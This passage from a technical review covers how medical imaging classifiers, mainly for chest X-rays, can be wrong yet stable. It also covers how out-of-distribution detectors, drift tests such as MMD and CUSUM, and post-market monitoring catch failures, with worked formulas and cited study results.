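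### Stable but wrong

A certificate that the prediction won't change when the image is altered doesn't guarantee that the diagnosis is correct. If something lowers the logit by the same amount in every altered copy, the classifier will give the same wrong answer for all of them.

A difference in prevalence can make a classifier give the same wrong answer for a radiograph and its altered copies. Suppose a classifier learned from patients of whom 2% had an effusion, and a hospital uses it where 20% do. The prevalence correction would add 2.5 to every logit. Without it, a radiograph that should get a logit of 1.5 gets −1.0, and its altered copies might get −0.8, −1.2 and −0.9. The classifier then wrongly answers "absent" for all four images.

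The retinal scans gave a similar result. A ResNet-18 classified only 63% of the images correctly, but it kept its original answer for an average of 91% of the altered copies. This figure slightly overstates the network's stability, because the 2° rotation left these tiny images unchanged. In the training data, 47% of the scans were normal and 8% showed drusen (small deposits under the retina), while the test set had equal numbers of all four classes. The network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers for them were as stable as its other answers.

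Kalita and Singh corrected the logits for the change in prevalence. This raised the share of drusen images recognised from 14% to 53%, averaged over all the models they tested on the scans. It also closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency. Retraining the whole network on retinal scans narrowed the gap but didn't remove it, so using networks trained on photographs can't be the only cause.

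They also produced the effect deliberately by removing 98% of the bird and cat images from a training set of photographs. They then tested the network on equal numbers of images from every class. It recognised 9% of the birds and cats, down from 77%, but its answer stayed the same for 82% of the altered copies, compared with 87% before.

Shortcuts and new equipment can also cause stable errors in chest X-ray classification. A chest drain remains visible after a small rotation or a light blur, so a network that relies on drains can keep giving the same wrong answer. If a new scanner raises every logit by 3, it raises the logits of the altered copies too. The check works only if the alteration disturbs the cause of the error.

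### A decisive test on chest X-rays

The missing experiment would compare the margin, disagreement and embedding shift on the same chest X-ray classifier, using radiologists' labels from the training hospital and at least two other hospitals. Radiologists would first confirm that the alterations leave each finding visible, since Kalita and Singh relied on a vision-language model for that check. Disagreement would come from the classifier's own logits, and embedding shift from both the classifier and RAD-DINO.

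The main test would compare right and wrong answers that have nearly equal margins for the same finding, keeping "present" and "absent" answers separate. Researchers would also match patients by age and X-ray view, and set separate thresholds for stable and unstable images. If the unstable group's low sensitivity disappeared, the threshold or the mix of patients would explain Shu and colleagues' result. If altering the image still moved wrong answers further than right ones with the same margin, the altered copies would be adding information that the margin doesn't provide.

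The test should also measure whether adding disagreement helps catch more errors in practice. Researchers would fit one error detector on the margin alone and another on the margin plus disagreement, using only the training hospital's labels. At the other hospitals, each detector would send the same number of cases to a radiologist, and the researchers would count the errors it caught. They should also compare a third method, average confidence over the copies, because it uses the same extra runs and did better than disagreement on photographs.

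## Detecting unfamiliar images and changes in the patient stream

Testing a classifier on altered copies of an image can't expose an error if the cause remains in the copies. For example, if someone files a skull X-ray as a chest X-ray, a chest classifier will still give it a probability of effusion, and a slightly rotated copy will probably get a similar one. Out-of-distribution detection instead measures how much an image resembles the training images. Hospitals can also compare hundreds of recent images with older ones to check whether their patients or machines have changed.

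### Reject, refer or answer with care

Researchers use "out-of-distribution" for three problems that need different responses.

| Kind of image | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Far | A skull X-ray | Reject it, because no answer could be right |
| Near | A chest X-ray showing a disease absent from training | Refer it to a radiologist |
| Shifted but valid | An ordinary effusion on a new machine's image | Answer, but check the thresholds and calibration |

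Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) describe far cases in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, where errors in hospital image archives send scans of other body parts to lung software. In a near case, the classifier may be right about every finding on its list and still miss the disease that matters. If shifted but valid images were rejected, a hospital that bought a new X-ray machine might lose the software's help with every image from it.

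### Energy and Mahalanobis distance

The simplest detector treats a low top probability as a sign of an unfamiliar image. The energy score uses the size of the logits as well as the gaps between them. For a classifier that chooses one of several classes,

energy = −ln(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

A higher energy suggests a less familiar image. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give an energy of −3.17, while logits of 0, −2 and −3 give −0.17. The top probability is 0.84 in both cases, because it depends only on the differences between the logits.

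Chest X-ray classifiers usually have a separate sigmoid for each finding, so the energy needs one term per finding:

energy = −sum over findings of ln(1 + e^z)

This version can rate a healthy chest as less familiar than a diseased one. If a healthy chest gets a logit of −4 for all 14 findings, its energy is −0.25. A chest with an effusion logit of 2 and −4 for the other 13 findings has an energy of −2.36, which counts as more familiar. A skull X-ray with 14 similarly low logits would have about the same energy as the healthy chest.

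Mahalanobis distance uses the network's internal features instead. Yue, Treanor and colleagues (2026), in *DBMF*, give the usual formula, in which v is the list of features for the new image, μ_k is the average list for training images of class k, and Σ is the covariance matrix:

distance² = smallest value over classes k of (v − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_k)

The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to departures in directions where the training images vary little.

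Take one class and two features, a and b. Both average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, perhaps because both rise with the exposure. The formula becomes

distance² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

An image with features (2, 2) has a squared distance of (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 4.4, and one with features (1.5, −1.5) has a squared distance of (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 22.5. The second image is closer to the average in a straight line (2.1 against 2.8), but its squared distance is larger because its features have opposite signs, whereas the two features usually rise and fall together in the training images. If the features follow bell curves, 95% of training images have a squared distance below 6.0, so a detector with that cutoff would accept the first image and flag the second.

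### Redrawing the image, or comparing it with distant training data

Reconstruction methods train a generative network on ordinary images, have it redraw each new image, and use the difference as the score:

score = average over pixels of (original − redrawn)²

A network trained to redraw images should struggle to redraw anything it hasn't learned. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* that such networks sometimes redraw abnormal structures faithfully, which hides them from detection.

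Their own method skips the redrawing. It adds noise to the image in five steps, and at each step a diffusion model estimates the noise. The score combines the direction of this path with how sharply it bends:

score = size of the summed noise estimates + size of their summed rates of change

The detector flags an image if its score would be unusual among ordinary validation images. It took 55 milliseconds per image, while a reconstruction method took 940.

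A direct comparison with the training images might be more sensitive, but developers often can't send those images to a hospital because of privacy rules or the size of the dataset. In *DIsoN*, Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025) make the comparison without moving the images. They train a network to distinguish one new image from all the training images and measure how long this takes, which should be less time if the new image is unfamiliar.

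1. The developer sends the hospital a network that starts with the disease classifier's feature-extracting layers.
2. The developer trains one copy to answer 0 for the training images. The hospital trains another to answer 1 for the new image, using random crops and other alterations so that the network can't simply memorise it.
3. The developer combines the two copies: new weights = 0.8 × developer's weights + 0.2 × hospital's weights.
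4. They repeat this until the combined network has recognised the new image five times in a row and is right about at least 85% of the training images. Fewer rounds mean a less familiar image.

The hospital and the developer exchange only weights, except in the version that worked best, where the hospital also sends the classifier's answer and the developer uses only training images of that class. Each new image takes 40 seconds to 4 minutes, so 500 X-rays a day would need roughly 6 to 33 hours of computing.

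### Results on chest X-rays

Wagner and colleagues tested DIsoN on CheXpert, following a 2023 benchmark by Anthony and Kamnitsas. The classifier had learned to detect cardiomegaly from images without medical devices. Each detector then had to separate another 1,000 device-free images from 1,000 that showed a pacemaker. The last column gives the share of pacemaker images that a detector accepts when its cutoff is set to accept 95% of the device-free ones.

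| Detector | AUROC | Pacemaker images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.63 | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.56 | 90% |
| CIDER, which trains the classifier to form tight clusters | 0.78 | 69% |
| DIsoN | 0.84 | 61% |

The best detector missed three in five X-rays with pacemakers, although a pacemaker is a bright metal object that a radiologist would see at once. It is unclear how much harm these misses would do, because an X-ray with a pacemaker is still a valid chest X-ray and the test did not measure whether the classifier was wrong about cardiomegaly. It measured only whether the detector could separate X-rays with pacemakers from those without.

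Abdi and colleagues tested their method on two chest X-ray collections, one of pneumonia and one of COVID-19. They treated healthy chests as familiar and diseased ones as near cases, meaning unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones. Their method detected near cases with AUROCs of 0.868 and 0.893, but an older score based on how typical an image is did better on both collections, with 0.904 and 0.937. Far cases came from other medical collections and should have been easier to detect. The method's AUROC for these was 1.000 with the pneumonia collection but only 0.707 with the COVID-19 one.

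The near tests also don't suit a chest X-ray classifier, which has to read diseased chests instead of refusing them. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a more relevant test, in which a classifier trained to distinguish types of pneumonia is given ChestX-ray14 images that show other findings.

### Results on other medical images

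*OpenMIBOOD* (2025) is a set of benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection in medical imaging. Wagner and colleagues used the part with microscope images of tumour cells. In that part, the near cases come from other scanners, stains or cancer types, and the far cases come from unrelated medical tasks.

| Detector | AUROC, near cases | AUROC, far cases |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.55 | 0.81 |
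| Mahalanobis distance | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| PALM, which describes each class by several typical examples | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| DIsoN | 0.69 | 0.98 |

The best detector for one network may not be the best for another. On a collection of endoscopy images, Yue and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.889 for energy and 0.841 for Mahalanobis distance with a ResNet-18. With a vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance did better, at 0.945 compared with 0.858 for energy.

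Images very different from the expected type can be easy to detect without a deep network. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical software company VUNO, tested two filters that separate photographs of the retina from other medical images, including chest X-rays. One used 39 hand-designed measurements, such as how round the bright area is and whether the corners are dark. The other was a ResNet-18. Both had an AUROC of 1.000. At the lowest resolution, the simple filter classified 99.9% of the external images correctly and took 31 milliseconds, while the ResNet-18 classified 99.7% correctly and took 183 milliseconds on the same kind of processor. Two of the four external image sources are also listed as training sources, so the test may have been easier than one using only new sources. A filter for chest X-rays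 would need other measurements, since the roundness of the bright area wouldn't help to identify them.

Both filters were trained on examples of what they should reject. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan found that a few such examples can help with near cases too. Their detector works alongside software that outlines lung tumours on CT scans. It uses the network's features around each supposed tumour and can be trained on as few as 40 labelled scans, half of them unsuitable. Its AUROC was above 0.93 for scans of patients who had a blood clot in the lung or who were suspected of having COVID-19 but proved negative, and above 0.99 for abdominal scans. The software usually outlined a false tumour with confidence on unsuitable scans, so users couldn't rely on an empty result as a warning.

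### The wrong-question objection

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores can't fix the underlying problem, which is that these methods don't measure whether an image comes from a different source. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images, while top probability and energy measure how strongly the classifier favours its answers.

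A classifier learns only the features that help it separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Mahalanobis distance barely distinguished the dogs from the familiar images, with an AUROC of 0.537 (chance is 0.5), because the classifier's training had not required it to tell dogs from cats. Similarly, a classifier trained only to detect effusions may have no features that respond to a broken rib.

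Even when the useful features exist, the detector has no way to identify them. Working with classifiers of everyday photographs, Li and colleagues raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the most informative directions. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one collection made detection worse on others.

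Generative models have a different problem. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image x is unfamiliar are proportional to

P(x | unfamiliar source) / P(x | familiar source)

A model of ordinary images estimates only the denominator of this ratio. Ensembles don't solve the problem either, because their networks agree more as the training data grow, even on images unlike any they were trained on.

A hospital couldn't rely on even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images to find a classifier's errors. Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet ranked patients better on the unfamiliar images from Hanoi than on those from the NIH. And a classifier that relies on chest drains to identify a pneumothorax will miss an untreated one in a familiar kind of image. Li and colleagues therefore want developers to decide whether they need a classifier that works on new kinds of image or one that flags them. These goals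 can conflict, since training a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar photographs lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by more than 10%.

The best defence of these detectors is narrower than the claims often made for them. None of a chest classifier's labels is correct for a skull X-ray, so rejecting the image can't discard a correct reading. Li and colleagues accept that adding an "anything else" class can work if its training examples resemble the images that will turn up. They doubt that this is realistic for applications such as self-driving cars, but Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan argue that many of a hospital's mistakes are predictable, such as an image of the wrong body part.

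Even a filter for misfiled images has to be very accurate, because such images are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is a skull X-ray. A filter that accepts 95% of chest X-rays would raise about 50 false alarms for each skull X-ray it caught, while one that accepts 99.9% would raise about one.

### Changes that no single image reveals

Checking images one at a time can miss some changes in the patient stream. Suppose 10% of the images in a classifier's original test were taken at the bedside, and at a new hospital the share is 50%. Each bedside image resembles some of the original ones, so a detector of unfamiliar images should not flag it. But if the classifier is worse at reading bedside images, it will make more errors overall. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) found large differences in performance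 between subgroups for a classifier of diabetic eye disease, with sensitivity ranging from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups.

A two-sample test compares a group of recent images with a group of earlier ones and estimates how often chance alone would produce such a large difference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single number, such as the predicted probability of effusion. It compares the share of images in each group that score below each possible value and finds the largest gap. If 80% of the old images and 65% of the new ones score below 0.2, and no other gap is larger, the test statistic is 0.15. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the gap has to exceed about 0.19 with 100 images in each group, or about 0.14 with 200.

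For many features at once, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) applies a nonlinear transformation φ to each image's features and compares the group averages:

MMD² = ‖average of φ(old images) − average of φ(new images)‖²

A program can judge whether the result is large by shuffling the images between the two groups, for example 999 times, and counting how often the shuffled groups differ as much. A third approach trains a network to tell old images from new ones and tests it on images it hasn't seen. If the network does better than guessing, the new images differ from the old ones.

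These tests need no labels, but they can't detect a change in what the labels mean, because the images and the classifier's outputs stay the same. Such a change is a form of what *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls concept drift.

### How many images a drift test needs

Koch and colleagues simulated changes in a collection of 130,486 retinal images. The trained network was the best of three tests.

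| Change | Training images per group | Test images per group | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images worse than any in the original set | 100 | 50 | 100% |
| More images of lower quality | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| More patients with other eye diseases | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| A different mix of men and women | 30,000 | 500 | 79% |

People can't see a patient's sex in a retinal image, which probably explains why the change in patients' sex was so hard to detect. Weaker changes in image quality were also harder to detect than stronger ones.

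*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) is the main chest X-ray study, covering 239,235 radiographs taken at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, before and after COVID-19 arrived in March 2020. Kore and colleagues applied MMD to a classifier's outputs together with features from an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. The test detected the first wave of COVID-19 after a delay, while the classifier's AUROC, averaged over 14 findings, barely changed.

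Kore and colleagues also changed the mix of patients artificially. With 4,000 images in each group, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. They couldn't explain the difference. The test detected an increase in men only at 40% with 4,000 images, and with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. A small hospital might need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

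The AUROC may have stayed stable because the classifier worked well on the new patients and the drift did little harm. The average may also have hidden a problem, since an AUROC for a fixed list of findings can't reveal a new disease that isn't on the list. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of patients from two hospital sites, the averaged measures moved by less than 3%, but the F1 scores for individual findings moved more. A hospital that has labels should therefore track each finding separately.

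### A drift alarm doesn't mean the classifier got worse

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested how useful such alarms are in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They ran two public DenseNet-121 classifiers, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR, on ChestX-ray14 images with 30 alterations, such as noise, blur and changes in brightness. One monitor applied MMD to a compressed version of the network's features, and another applied it to the logits for five findings. Each compared 200 reference images with 200 altered ones. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the tests and the logit monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, each raised only one or two alarms in 30 tests.

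Many of the alarms that make the feature monitor look more sensitive may not matter, because some changes in the features don't affect the output of a network's last layer. For example, if a logit is feature 1 minus feature 2, and a new machine raises both by 3, the logit doesn't change. Badea and colleagues calculated changes of this kind for the real networks and added them directly to the features. The feature monitor raised an alarm in all six tests and the logit monitor raised none, while the classifiers' outputs stayed the same to 13 decimal places.

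They then tested how well each signal predicted harm on a kind of alteration and a network that hadn't been used to fit the prediction. The shift in the average probability best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen, with a typical error of 0.0068. Assuming the average harm from the other alterations gave an error of 0.0148. For losses in AUROC, though, the shift in the average probability did worse than that assumption, and the feature monitor did best. AUROC depends only on how the images are ranked, and the average probability can shift without changing that ranking.

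Both classifiers were fairly weak on these images, with average AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the 0.75 minimum the researchers had set in advance. Two other network designs, with AUROCs of about 0.77, gave the same result in the test with unchanged outputs. Badea and colleagues suggest checking the machines and image processing after a feature alarm. An alarm tied to harm would justify stronger steps, such as having people review the outputs or recalibrating the classifier.

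### Monitoring in hospitals

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) used past images to simulate the monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray products at two NHS organisations in the UK. For each image, they computed Hotelling's T², the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average image. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

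At one site, this method flagged 78 of 898 images. In a breakdown of 66 flagged images, 43 had poor positioning, 16 showed implants or devices, and 12 had artefacts. Erenstein and colleagues' check of MIMIC-CXR showed that ordinary images often have such flaws too. Because the method sets its cutoff near the 90th percentile, it will flag nearly a tenth of almost any collection, so the number of flags isn't evidence of drift.

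For the products' answers, Luis and colleagues used a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small pieces of evidence over time. Suppose a product should report an effusion in a share p of patients like this one, and the hospital wants to know if the odds have doubled. Each answer changes the running total:

"present" adds ln(2 / (1 + p)), and "absent" subtracts ln(1 + p)

If the expected rate p is 0.10, each "present" adds 0.60 to the total and each "absent" subtracts 0.095. The total tends to fall at that rate. If the odds double, the rate rises to 18% and the total tends to climb until it crosses an alarm limit. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) explains that such limits have to balance false alarms against delay in detecting a real change.

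One product triggered alarms for three findings and the other for one. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 20 charts would produce one false alarm on average, and some of these four alarms may be due to chance. This part of the study couldn't include the second site because the platform had deleted that site's data after 30 days.

Counting the scans a program processes can reveal failures that no image test would detect. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic in the United States monitors 17 of its own programs for CT, MRI and PET scans. The weekly number of scans processed by two of them fell to zero. In one case, staff had changed the description attached to the scans, so the routing system no longer recognised them. In the other, a change to the hospital's computer systems had disconnected the program.

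### What regulators ask for

Manufacturers of medical AI must monitor their products after sale. Koch and colleagues describe this duty under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which tightened earlier requirements, and under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. The FDA has also introduced predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance how it may update a product. Koch and colleagues propose drift tests as one part of monitoring after sale. *TRIAGE* (2026), which is guidance rather than law, recommends tracking predicted risks, confidence and image features, and regularly checking the model on newly labelled patients. It also warns that a stable average can hide drift in a subgroup.

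Monitoring becomes more important if software reports some images without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) considers this possibility for the UK. Hospitals normally catch errors partly by comparing different radiologists' readings, which they can't do if no radiologist sees the image. The paper suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software calls normal. Finding no errors in about 300 images would suggest an error rate below 1%. A hospital that wanted the same assurance for bedside images alone would need about 300 bedside images in its sample.
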